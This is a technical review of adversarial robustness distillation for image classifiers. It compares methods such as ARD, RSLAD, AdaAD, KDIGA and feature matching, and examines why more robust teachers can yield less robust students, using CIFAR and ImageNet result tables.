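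As with features, matching outputs on clean images does not control how fast those outputs change when the image changes slightly. Suppose the teacher's cat score leads its dog score by 2, and this lead rises by 10 per unit of one pixel's brightness, measured from 0 to 1. A student can match the lead of 2 while its own lead rises by 100 per unit. Darkening the pixel by 8/255 then reduces the teacher's lead by 0.3 and the student's by 3.1, which is enough to change the student's answer. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument formally.

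Randomly cropping and flipping the training images lets the student be compared with the teacher at more points, which helps slightly. It raised one student's robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%. Adding the true labels to the loss greatly reduces robustness. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the labels 1% of the weight, the robust accuracy of a student trained from a ResNet-18 teacher fell from 38.21% to 28.36%, and at 5% it fell to 9.65%. The student's clean accuracy rose to 91.58%, fifteen points above the teacher's, probably because it used non-robust patterns that the teacher had learned not to use.

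### Four ways to put the attack back

Adversarial distillation attacks the student during training, as adversarial training does, but takes some or all of its targets from the teacher. The table compares four versions. $S$ and $T$ are the student's and teacher's predictions, $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ is the attacked image and $y$ is the true label. KL(a, b) is the divergence between predictions a and b, and the table omits temperatures.

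| Method | The attack maximises | The student minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD (2019) | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), y)$ | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x))$ |
| IAD (2021) | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), y)$ | $w\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x)) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), S(x))$, with $w = T_y(x')^{\beta}$ |
| RSLAD (2021) | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x))$ | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x))$ |
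| AdaAD (2023) | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x'))$ | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x'))$ |

ARD, the method of Goldblum and colleagues, keeps the ordinary PGD attack on the true label. It trains the student so that its output on the attacked image matches the teacher's output on the clean image. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes the true label from the student's loss.

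IAD reduces the teacher's weight on images where the attack also fools the teacher. The weight $w$ is the probability the teacher assigns to the correct class on the attacked image, raised to a power β. If that probability is 0.3 and β is 1, the teacher's prediction gets a weight of 0.3 and the student's prediction on the clean image gets 0.7. According to *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (Park and Min, 2024), this reduction matters most late in training, when the teacher becomes less reliable on examples crafted against the student.

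RSLAD uses the teacher's soft labels everywhere, including in the attack. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* that hard labels discard much of what a robust teacher has learned. But RSLAD doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes, and their own teacher misclassifies 15% of clean test images. When the teacher misclassifies an image, Park and Min swap the probabilities it gives to the wrong class and the true class before the student learns from them, and they train the student only on the clean version of that image.

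AdaAD trains the student to match the teacher's output on the attacked image. If an attack lowers the teacher's probability for "cat" from 0.8 to 0.6, AdaAD trains the student towards 0.6, whereas RSLAD trains it towards 0.8, which makes the student steadier than the teacher. AdaAD's attack searches for the image where student and teacher disagree most, so the large teacher has to run at every attack step. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, timed AdaAD at 10.6 minutes per epoch on CIFAR-100. Attacking the student alone cut that to 2.3 minutes but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.06% to 25.62%.

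Goldblum and colleagues had already tried two similar changes to ARD. Choosing attacks to maximize the student's divergence from the teacher lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Using the teacher's prediction on the attacked image as the target lowered both clean accuracy and robustness. The later methods may have succeeded because they changed the attack and the targets together, or because of other differences in training.

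### What ARD originally showed, and later tests

In the main ARD experiment, the teacher was a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 with 46.2 million parameters, and the MobileNetV2 student had 2.3 million.

| MobileNetV2 trained with | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| Clean-image distillation | 85.60% | 21.69% |
| ARD | 82.63% | 50.42% |

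ARD made the small network more robust but took 41 hours to train, as long as adversarial training. Clean-image distillation took five hours. A faster version of ARD, which uses each gradient to update both the attack and the weights, also took five hours and reached 37.07%.

Much of ARD's robustness comes from the attack used in training rather than from the teacher. With a ResNet-18 teacher that had no adversarial training, the student reached 44.61% robust accuracy, about two points below adversarial training without a teacher. A robust ResNet-18 teacher raised this to 50.22%. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) similarly found that RSLAD students keep some robustness when the teacher is not robust. RSLAD uses the teacher's outputs only on clean images, which even a non-robust teacher mostly classifies correctly.

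Goldblum and colleagues also stressed that a student can be more robust than its teacher, since that robust ResNet-18 teacher scored only 44.46%. But the teacher was weak for a model of its kind, as Zi and colleagues reached 49.11% with the same architecture and training method under a similar attack.

ARD appeared before AutoAttack, but two later studies used AutoAttack to test ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. Both used WideResNet-34-10 teachers, whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.08% in Zi and colleagues' study and 56.94% in Lee and colleagues'.

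| Method | Zi and colleagues, clean | Zi and colleagues, AutoAttack | Lee and colleagues, clean | Lee and colleagues, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.38% | 45.83% | 84.52% | 41.12% |
| TRADES | 81.93% | 49.23% | 82.46% | 47.09% |
| ARD | 83.93% | 49.19% | 85.04% | 49.49% |
| IAD | 83.24% | 49.10% | 84.33% | 50.09% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 83.59% | 52.13% |
| AdaAD | not tested | not tested | 84.74% | 52.79% |

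In Zi and colleagues' test, ARD and IAD were no more robust than TRADES, which needs no teacher, though ARD's clean accuracy was two points higher. RSLAD did better in both studies. Part of its lead in the first may come from longer training, since Zi and colleagues trained it for 300 epochs but kept ARD's original settings, which specify 200. AdaAD's small lead over RSLAD reversed with a MobileNetV2 student and a stronger teacher on CIFAR-100, where Lee and colleagues measured 23.80% for AdaAD and 26.18% for RSLAD.

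### Matching input gradients

Clean-image distillation fails because it leaves the student's slopes free. One remedy is to match the teacher's penultimate features as well as its outputs. Another is to match the slopes directly, using the same input gradient that PGD follows. KDIGA, the method of Shao and colleagues, adds a penalty on the difference between the two networks' input gradients to ordinary distillation:

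$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T(x)) + \lambda_3\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(T(x), y)\big\|_2$$

Every term uses clean images, so training needs no PGD.

Shao and colleagues offer a proof that the student is at least as robust as the teacher under two assumptions. One is a perfect student, whose total loss is zero on every image. The other is local linearity, meaning that both networks' scores change linearly with the input throughout the radius in which the teacher is robust. Writing $g_S$ and $g_T$ for the slopes of the scores, a perturbation δ gives

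$$S(x+\delta) = S(x) + g_S^{\top}\delta = T(x) + g_T^{\top}\delta = T(x+\delta)$$

The two networks then agree everywhere within the radius, and a perturbation that cannot change the teacher's answer cannot change the student's.

No real network is a perfect student, because cross-entropy reaches zero only when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, which finite scores never produce. The proof also has a gap, because it requires the slope of every class score to match, while the loss matches only one weighted combination of the slopes. That is enough with two classes but not with more. Suppose both networks give a cat image probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.25 for truck, and the teacher's scores do not respond to the input at all. Some change to the image raises the student's dog score and lowers its truck score by the same amount. The two effects cancel in the loss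 gradient, so the networks match perfectly by KDIGA's measure, but an attacker can still push the student's dog score above its cat score.

The local linearity assumption also fails. For a KDIGA student on CIFAR-10, Shao and colleagues measured a gap of 4.9 between the true loss and its linear approximation at 8/255. A cross-entropy of 4.9 means a probability below 1% for the correct class, so an approximation with that much error can miss a complete change in the network's prediction. The gap was 10.3 after ordinary distillation and 21.7 after ordinary training, so KDIGA makes the network more linear, but not nearly enough for the guarantee to hold.

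The students' accuracy confirms this. A MobileNetV2 trained with KDIGA reached 17.81% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 5.97% for ordinary distillation and 56.68% for the teacher. Even at 1/255, it was 22 points behind the teacher. Shao and colleagues call KDIGA comparable to ARD, which reached 20.73% in their test. But they gave the true labels half the weight in both methods. When Goldblum and colleagues left the labels out, ARD reached 50.42% with the same kind of student and teacher.

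KDIGA looks better on ImageNet, where Shao and colleagues could not get ARD to converge. With a robust ResNet-50 as teacher, a ResNet-18 student had 31.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 0.003 (slightly less than 1/255), compared with 42.5% for the teacher. At 0.01, the student's accuracy fell to 3.9% and the teacher's to 30.0%. One would expect the gap to widen, because a linear approximation gets less accurate with distance.

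IGDM, by Lee and colleagues, matches gradients without computing them. It adds and subtracts the attack's perturbation δ and compares how much each network's output changes between the two points:

$$L_{\mathrm{IGDM}} = D\big(S(x+\delta) - S(x-\delta),\; T(x+\delta) - T(x-\delta)\big)$$

For a nearly linear network, this change is about twice the slope along δ. If the teacher's cat score falls by 1 between the two points and the student's falls by 4, the loss pushes the student's drop towards 1. Each comparison covers every class but only one direction, which varies with the attack. Lee and colleagues found that, in three robust CIFAR-100 teachers, the non-linear part made up less than 2% of the output at 8/255. However, they tested this with random noise, which usually disturbs a network much less than an attack does.

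IGDM is added to other distillation methods. On CIFAR-10, it raised AdaAD's accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.79% to 54.02%, and RSLAD's from 52.13% to 53.10%. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100 with a stronger teacher, where AdaAD rose from 28.06% to 30.32% and ARD from 24.77% to 28.79%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Adding a direct gradient penalty to ARD instead never raised it above 25.33%, and a heavy penalty severely reduced clean accuracy. Replacing the teacher's change in output with zero, which trains the student to keep its output constant, gave about 26%. The teacher's gradients therefore seem to provide useful information beyond encouraging the student's output to stay constant.

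These results need replication. In 22 of the 30 rows of the main CIFAR-100 comparison, accuracy under FGSM is exactly 4.00 points higher than under PGD. Separate measurements would almost never produce that pattern, so at least one of those two columns probably contains an error. The AutoAttack column does not show the same pattern.

### Using a clean teacher as well

A robust teacher is a poor guide to ordinary images. The TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 classifies 84.92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a much smaller ResNet-56 trained without attacks reaches 93.18%. The ResNet-56, however, scores zero under PGD. Two-teacher methods give each network the task it does well. MTARD, an early example, minimises

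$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x), T_{\text{clean}}(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'), T_{\text{robust}}(x')\big)$$

The two terms can pull the student's weights in different directions because the clean teacher relies on non-robust patterns. The robust teacher also becomes less accurate on the attacked images as the student improves. *CIARD* (2025) addresses both problems. When an attack fools the clean teacher, an extra loss term pushes the student's prediction away from the teacher's wrong prediction. After the first 50 of 300 epochs, the robust teacher also trains on the new adversarial examples at a very low learning rate.

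| Method | Teachers | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | Robust | 83.99% | 53.94% | 83.20% | 53.25% |
| MTARD | Clean and robust | 87.36% | 50.83% | 89.26% | 44.16% |
| B-MTARD, a later version | Clean and robust | 88.20% | 51.68% | 89.09% | 47.56% |
| CIARD | Clean and robust | 88.87% | 51.70% | 89.51% | 47.67% |

CIARD's ResNet-18 is almost five points more accurate than RSLAD's on clean CIFAR-10 images and about two points less robust. Its MobileNetV2 is six points more accurate on clean images and almost six points less robust. The paper ranks methods mainly by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which puts CIARD first on CIFAR-10, but someone who mainly needs robustness would choose RSLAD. CIARD's advantage over B-MTARD under PGD is 0.02 points on one network and 0.11 on the other. The main tables contain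 no AutoAttack results, and their Square Attack test allows only 100 queries.

Even so, a clean teacher seems to be a much better source of clean accuracy than the true labels. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the labels 30% of the weight in ARD, their MobileNetV2 reached 90.57% on clean images but only 25.18% under 20-step PGD. CIARD's MobileNetV2 is one point less accurate on clean images and 22 points more robust. The training recipes differ, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

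## Matching a robust teacher's internal features

Researchers have matched a robust teacher's hidden layers both to avoid adversarial training and to improve it, with very different results.

### Rebuilding the training images

The idea goes back to an experiment that had no matching loss for the student at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce a robust network if the training images contained only robust features. Nobody can edit such features directly, so they used a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. (An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.) For each training image $x$, they built a new image $x_r$ by solving

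$$\min_{x_r}\; \big\|g(x_r) - g(x)\big\|_2$$

where $g$ gives the robust network's activations at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. The search started from another training image, picked at random, and took 1,000 gradient steps through the pixels. To rebuild a photograph of a cat, for example, the program might start from a truck and change its pixels until the robust network's features matched those of the cat. The new image gets the label "cat". Patterns that the robust network ignores stay roughly as they were in the truck photograph, and because the starting images are random, those leftover patterns do not help predict the label.

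Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on real ones.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
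| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The control in the second row shows that rebuilding images does not create robustness by itself. But at a budget of 0.5, the new network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Some of this gap arises because rebuilt images differ from real ones. At a budget of 0.25, one such network reached 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way and 48.27% on real test images.

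Later tests were less favourable. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, Vaishnavi and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 2.3%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured 18.93% at a budget of 0.5. They also trained networks on rebuilt images with methods that learn features without labels, and the least robust of these scored 0.23% under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They concluded that robust features in the data are not enough without changes to how the model trains.

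One likely reason is that some attacks do not depend on patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these attacks "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Removing non-robust patterns from the images cannot prevent a new network from developing its own blind spots.

### Robust Representation Matching

Vaishnavi and colleagues dropped the rebuilt dataset and put the same match directly into the student's loss. Their method, Robust Representation Matching, starts with an adversarially trained teacher whose weights stay fixed. Each batch of clean images goes through both networks, and the student's weights are then updated to lower

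$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x), y\big) + D\big(g_S(x),\, g_T(x)\big)$$

Here $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the penultimate-layer activations of the student and teacher. The distance $D$ uses cosine similarity on CIFAR-10 and the ℓ2 distance on Restricted-ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Training adds only one forward pass through the teacher and needs no adversarial attacks.

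The weight λ on the true labels is tiny, for example 0.005. It cannot be zero, because the feature term does not train the student's final layer. Above about 0.01, robustness fell as the label weight increased, much as it did in clean-image output matching. Below 0.00005, the student no longer classified ordinary images well.

The teacher's and student's feature vectors must have the same length. A ResNet-18 produces 512 penultimate features and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048, so Vaishnavi and colleagues added a layer to the ResNet-50 that reduces its features to 512. Unlike a projection head, this layer stays in the finished classifier, so the class scores depend directly on the matched features.

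They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They tested it with AutoPGD, one of the two PGD versions in AutoAttack, using 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Clean | AutoPGD | Minutes | Minutes with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.50% | 48.38% | 1,808 | – |
| PGD adversarial training, faster settings | 83.73% | 50.47% | 193 | – |
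| "Free" adversarial training | 77.74% | 45.20% | 58 | – |
| Feature matching, VGG-11 teacher | 76.17% | 49.30% | 30 | 58 |
| Feature matching, ResNet-18 teacher | 80.32% | 48.67% | 32 | 92 |

"Free" adversarial training reuses gradients, as the faster version of ARD does. Feature matching was more than 50 times faster than the first row, but most of that advantage comes from lower-precision arithmetic, a better learning-rate schedule and fewer epochs. It was about six times faster than the second row, which uses the same arithmetic and a similar schedule, or two to three times faster once the teacher's training is included.

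The ResNet-18 teacher scored 82.60% on clean images and 51.30% under a slightly shorter AutoPGD attack, both higher than its larger student's scores. The VGG-11 teacher, however, scored 44.11% under attack, five points below its student.

The main reported speed-up is on Restricted-ImageNet, with an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 3 and an adversarially trained AlexNet as the teacher. The attack was AutoPGD with 20 steps and five restarts.

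| Network and training | Clean | AutoPGD | Hours | Hours with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, adversarial (the teacher) | 87.67% | 75.24% | 33 | – |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 95.47% | 84.36% | 254 | – |
| ResNet-50, feature matching | 88.19% | 67.90% | 14 | 47 |
| VGG-16, adversarial | 92.40% | 80.91% | 400 | – |
| VGG-16, feature matching | 87.86% | 73.30% | 33 | 66 |

Feature matching trained the ResNet-50 about 18 times faster than adversarial training did. Each epoch took about a seventh of the time, and training ran for 60 epochs instead of 150. When the teacher's training time is included, feature matching was 5.4 times faster. The ResNet-50 lost seven points of clean accuracy and more than 16 points of robust accuracy, while the VGG-16 lost about five and eight points, respectively.

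The two students' clean accuracy was at most half a point higher than their AlexNet teacher's, and their robust accuracy was two to seven points lower. On this dataset, the method is therefore only useful to someone who needs a ResNet-50 or VGG-16 for reasons other than accuracy.

Vaishnavi and colleagues found that matching a robust teacher's features gave students much higher robust accuracy than matching its outputs. They trained the students on clean CIFAR-10 images and measured robustness with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. With a ResNet-18 teacher, a ResNet-50 student reached 2.83% robust accuracy from output matching and 46.18% from feature matching. With a VGG-11 teacher, the figures were 20.89% and 47.24%. Adversarial training gave 48.49%.

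This comparison also casts doubt on some earlier results for output matching. The output-matched students, trained at a temperature of 30, seemed fairly robust when Vaishnavi and colleagues attacked them at a temperature of 1, as in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments. Attacking at a temperature of 30 removed most of that robustness, as a similar correction had for defensive distillation. Part of the 38.21% that Goldblum and colleagues measured for their best clean-image student may therefore be gradient masking.

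Feature matching does poorly when the student is simpler than the teacher. With a ResNet-50 teacher, a ResNet-50 student reached 47.54% robust accuracy at the same ℓ2 budget, but a ResNet-18 student reached 40.56% and a VGG-11 student only 23.74%. The VGG-11 reached 46.08% with adversarial training and no teacher. Vaishnavi and colleagues suspect that simpler networks cannot learn the features that a complex teacher uses.

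### Matching several layers on blended images

Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, also avoided adversarial examples, but matched features at the end of every block of the network. For each channel, they kept only the largest activation in its grid, a rough measure of how strongly the channel responds. They then scaled the resulting vector $a$ to length 1 and minimised

$$\left\| \frac{a_T}{\|a_T\|_2} - \frac{a_S}{\|a_S\|_2} \right\|_2^2$$

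This is cosine similarity in another form, since it equals $2 - 2\cos(a_T, a_S)$. Taking the maximum also discards position.

The training images come from mixup, which blends two images and their labels. For example, an image that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets a label in the same proportions. The loss then compares student and teacher between the original training images as well as on them. Awais and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the loss on blended images is an upper bound on the loss under attack, including the loss measured against the teacher's outputs. Reducing the loss on blended images would therefore limit how much the student and teacher can disagree on attacked images, which matching them on clean images normally does not do. However, the proof covers only two-class problems and simple fully connected networks, and it applies to outputs rather than features.

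The ablation removes parts of the method one at a time, which clearly isolates the effect of the feature term. The student was a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, attacked with 100-step PGD at a perturbation bound of 8/255.

| Training signal besides the labels | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 89.38% | 0.21% |
| Channel features | 92.87% | 48.38% |
| Channel features and soft labels | 91.17% | 49.53% |
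| Channel features and mixup | 92.50% | 52.29% |
| All three | 90.76% | 56.65% |

The channel features alone account for most of the robustness, and soft labels alone provide almost none. The pattern was the same under AutoAttack, where the full method scored 53.93%, the version without mixup 47.38%, and soft labels alone zero. For the same architecture, TRADES is listed at 53.08% under AutoAttack with 84.92% clean accuracy, so the full method roughly matched its robustness and kept about six points more clean accuracy. However, the full method had a strong robust teacher, and TRADES did not.

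Awais and colleagues also tested which layers to match, keeping mixup and soft labels in every case. Matching only an early block gave 17.24% accuracy under PGD, a middle block 39.37% and the last block 33.13%. Matching the middle and last blocks together gave 52.79%, close to the 56.65% from matching all of them. The last block therefore provides only part of what the student needs, at least when each channel is reduced to its maximum.

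The method works less well as students shrink. A WideResNet-16-10 reached 43.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, just below the 44.51% from adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD, a student half as wide reached 36.95%, compared with 48.11% for adversarial training, and a WideResNet-10-1 reached 1.15%, compared with 38.85%. Matching on clean images thus fails for small networks, which are the main reason to use distillation.

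The WideResNet-16-10 student scored 47.31% under the version of AutoPGD that Vaishnavi and colleagues used, almost four points above its full AutoAttack score. Their own Robust Representation Matching students would probably also score a few points lower under AutoAttack than under AutoPGD.

### Adding features to adversarial training

Training a small robust network therefore requires adding adversarial examples back into training. The feature-matching term then has to improve on output-matching methods such as ARD and RSLAD.

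*Feature Distillation With Guided Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) matches penultimate features with a contrastive loss. The loss pulls the student's and teacher's features for the same image together and pushes features for images of different classes apart, using 16,384 non-matching images per comparison. Similarity is the inner product of the two vectors after scaling. The matching pairs use images that PGD has altered to distort the features as much as possible. Images that the teacher tends to misclassify get less weight. The student's last layer remains vulnerable after this stage, so Bai and colleagues fine-tune the whole network with ordinary adversarial training.

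They tested ResNet-18 students with 20-step PGD, not AutoAttack, using two teachers of similar robustness.

| Training | ResNet-18 teacher | WideResNet-34-10 teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Output matching, clean images | 40.13% | 4.63% |
| Output matching, attacked images (ARD) | 51.21% | 45.65% |
| Contrastive feature matching | 42.12% | 40.60% |
| Contrastive matching, then adversarial training | 52.75% | 49.42% |

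Feature matching avoids the collapse that occurs when output matching is used with the WideResNet teacher. But the final adversarial training adds about ten points in both columns, and the resulting students beat ARD by only 1.5 and 3.8 points. The comparison includes no student that received the adversarial training without the feature stage, so some of that lead may come from the extra training.

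Much of the advantage over ARD seems to come from weighting the images. With a WideResNet-34-2 student, ARD scored 50.16% and the full contrastive method 55.19%. Applying the same weights to ARD raised its score to 54.23%, about one point below the full method. Bai and colleagues also report 54.23% for their own method without the weights, so one of these figures may be a misprint.

*Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) compares the student's and teacher's features across a batch rather than image by image. It compares their covariance, meaning how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. Projection heads on both backbones first convert the features to a common size. The covariance matrix covers clean and attacked versions of the same images, so it also includes how features of the clean images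 relate to features of the attacked ones.

Matching the covariance of the teacher's and student's features does not ensure that the features match on individual images. Suppose a teacher's feature is 1 for a cat and −1 for a truck, while the student's is −1 for the cat and 1 for the truck. Both features have the same variance, so the loss is zero even though the student's feature is wrong for every image. Dong and colleagues therefore keep output matching on clean and attacked images and add two loss terms. One matches the similarities between the predictions for different images, and the other pulls the student's statistics on attacked images towards its statistics on clean ones.

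They justify the method with a strong correlation between how much an attack changes the variance of the features and how far robust accuracy falls. But the points on each line come from one model under increasingly strong attacks. A larger attack budget should change the features more and lower accuracy, whether or not the change in features causes the drop in accuracy.

The results under AutoAttack are better evidence. With a WideResNet-28-10 teacher, a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 scored 51.27% with output matching alone, 52.43% with one of the three statistical terms added, and 53.78% with all three. Covariance matching therefore probably contributes about one point. The results also depend on how the distance between covariance matrices is measured. The best results came from a distance that gives more weight to the weaker directions of variation. With a plain sum of squared differences,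 the full method scored 52.10%, less than a point above output matching alone.

Yin, Xiao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment*, also published in 2024, train the student to base its decision on the same parts of the image as the teacher. They take the grids of activations $A_k$ from the last convolutional layer and add them up, using the final layer's weights $w_k$ for a class:

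$$\mathrm{CAM}(x) = \sum_k w_k A_k(x)$$

The result is a map of the evidence for that class at each position. The loss is the squared error between the student's map and the teacher's, resized if necessary. In a ResNet, averaging the map over all positions gives the class score apart from a constant. Matching the maps is therefore close to matching the outputs with position information added, and it constrains individual channels much less than ordinary feature matching does.

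With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, their ResNet-18 scored 52.66% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.41% for AdaAD. With a WideResNet-28-10 teacher, the lead shrank to 0.37 points. Both leads reflect the combined effect of aligning the maps, matching the ranking of the classes instead of their exact probabilities, and including the map difference in the attack. In the ablation, the student was most robust with both map alignment and rank matching, but the paper shows these results only in a chart.

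*Efficient Robustness for Small Models via Dual Adversarial Distillation with Hybrid Supervision* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It trains the student on attacks of several strengths, with both fixed and adaptive targets from the teacher. It also encourages features to stay consistent across attack strengths and uses several projection modules to help bring the student's feature distribution closer to the teacher's. The researchers claim state-of-the-art robustness for small models, but the abstract gives no figures, so it does not show how much the features contribute.

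### The feature term or the adversarial examples

Feature matching helps more when the student trains on clean images than when it trains on attacked ones. On clean images, adding channel features to soft labels raised the accuracy of Awais and colleagues' student under AutoAttack from zero to 47.38%. When training already included attacked images, the feature term in Dong and colleagues' method added about one point. Robust features and PGD both limit how much the student's response shifts under small changes to the image, which would explain why the features add less once PGD is in use.

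Dong and colleagues also trained their full method with a one-step attack instead of a multi-step one. The ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 53.78% to 51.06%, about as much as when they kept the multi-step attack but removed all three statistical terms, leaving only output matching (51.27%).

Gains of about one point are also hard to distinguish from chance. When Awais and colleagues trained their full method five times, its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.77 points, so two training runs could easily differ by a point without any real improvement.

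## Why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student

The choice of teacher can change a student's robust accuracy by ten points, far more than adding a feature term to adversarial training does. Zi and colleagues reported in 2021 that a student's robustness rises with the teacher's only up to a point, then levels off or falls, an effect known as robust saturation. The most robust teacher available may therefore not be the best choice.

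Lee and Chung examined this effect on a larger scale. They took 15 robust models from RobustBench and used each one to teach a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six adversarial distillation methods. The teachers scored between 55.54% and 73.71% under AutoAttack, while a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.46%. Students of the most robust teacher, Bartoldson and colleagues' 94-layer network, averaged 43.17%, about three points below the TRADES model. The best students averaged 51.87%, and their teacher, a WideResNet-34-10, ranked fourteenth of the 15 in robustness.

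A less robust teacher is not a safe choice either, since students of the least robust one averaged 45.37%. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between a teacher's robustness and its students' average robustness is about −0.33. With so few teachers, that is too weak to show that more robust teachers are generally worse, but it does show that a teacher's own robustness is a poor guide to how robust its students will be.

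### The capacity gap

A capacity gap, the usual explanation for robust saturation, does not fully account for it. The idea is that a large teacher can learn a complicated decision boundary that a small student cannot reproduce, so the student gains less as the teacher grows. This is plausible because small networks struggle with adversarial training. But if capacity were the only cause, teachers of the same size should produce similar students, and a teacher no larger than the student should not cause saturation, and Lee and Chung's results contradict both predictions.

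| Teacher architecture | Parameters | Teacher, AutoAttack | Students' average, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.37% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 42.05% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 59.53% | 48.50% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 70.69% | 46.40% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.20% |

Across all 15 teachers, size has almost no correlation (0.06) with the students' average robustness. The two WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same number of parameters, but their students' robustness differs by more than six points. The ResNet-18 teacher left its students less robust than TRADES did, even though they share its architecture. A teacher 24 times larger raised the students' robustness to 50.20%.

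### Attacks that transfer to the teacher

Lee and Chung looked instead at how the teacher responds to attacks made against the student. Let $\delta_S$ be a perturbation computed to fool the student and $\delta_T$ one computed to fool the teacher. They count an image as a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

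The condition holds when the teacher's prediction under the student's attack is closer to its prediction under its own attack than to its clean prediction. Suppose a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.5 under its own attack, with "dog" taking the rest. If the student's attack lowers "cat" to 0.6, the left side (the divergence from the clean prediction) is 0.31 and the right side (the divergence from the prediction under the teacher's own attack) is 0.02, so the attack transfers. If it lowers "cat" only to 0.88, the left side is 0.002 and the right side is 0.33, so the attack does not transfer.

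The attack can count as transferable even if the teacher still classifies the image correctly. The two failing teachers that Lee and Chung checked correctly classified about 99% of attacked training images. The amount of confidence that teachers lose varies.

For a closer comparison, Lee and Chung picked two teachers whose students did well and two whose students did badly, and distilled each into a ResNet-18 with RSLAD. The table names each teacher after the first author of the paper that introduced it. Overfitting in the table means the drop in 20-step PGD accuracy from the best epoch to the last.

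| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Overfitting, points | Share of attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 98.1% |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 67.7% |
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 19.9% |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 14.9% |

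The Rebuffi and Gowal teachers are within a point of each other in robustness, but their students are almost ten points apart. The two teachers differ clearly in transferability, which has a correlation of about 0.94 with the students' average robustness over all 15 teachers.

This high correlation does not prove that transferability is the cause. The share depends on the student as well as the teacher. For the Bartoldson teacher, changing only the distillation method raised it from 19.9% to 32.6%. The share is therefore partly a result of training, and it can be measured only after a student has been trained.

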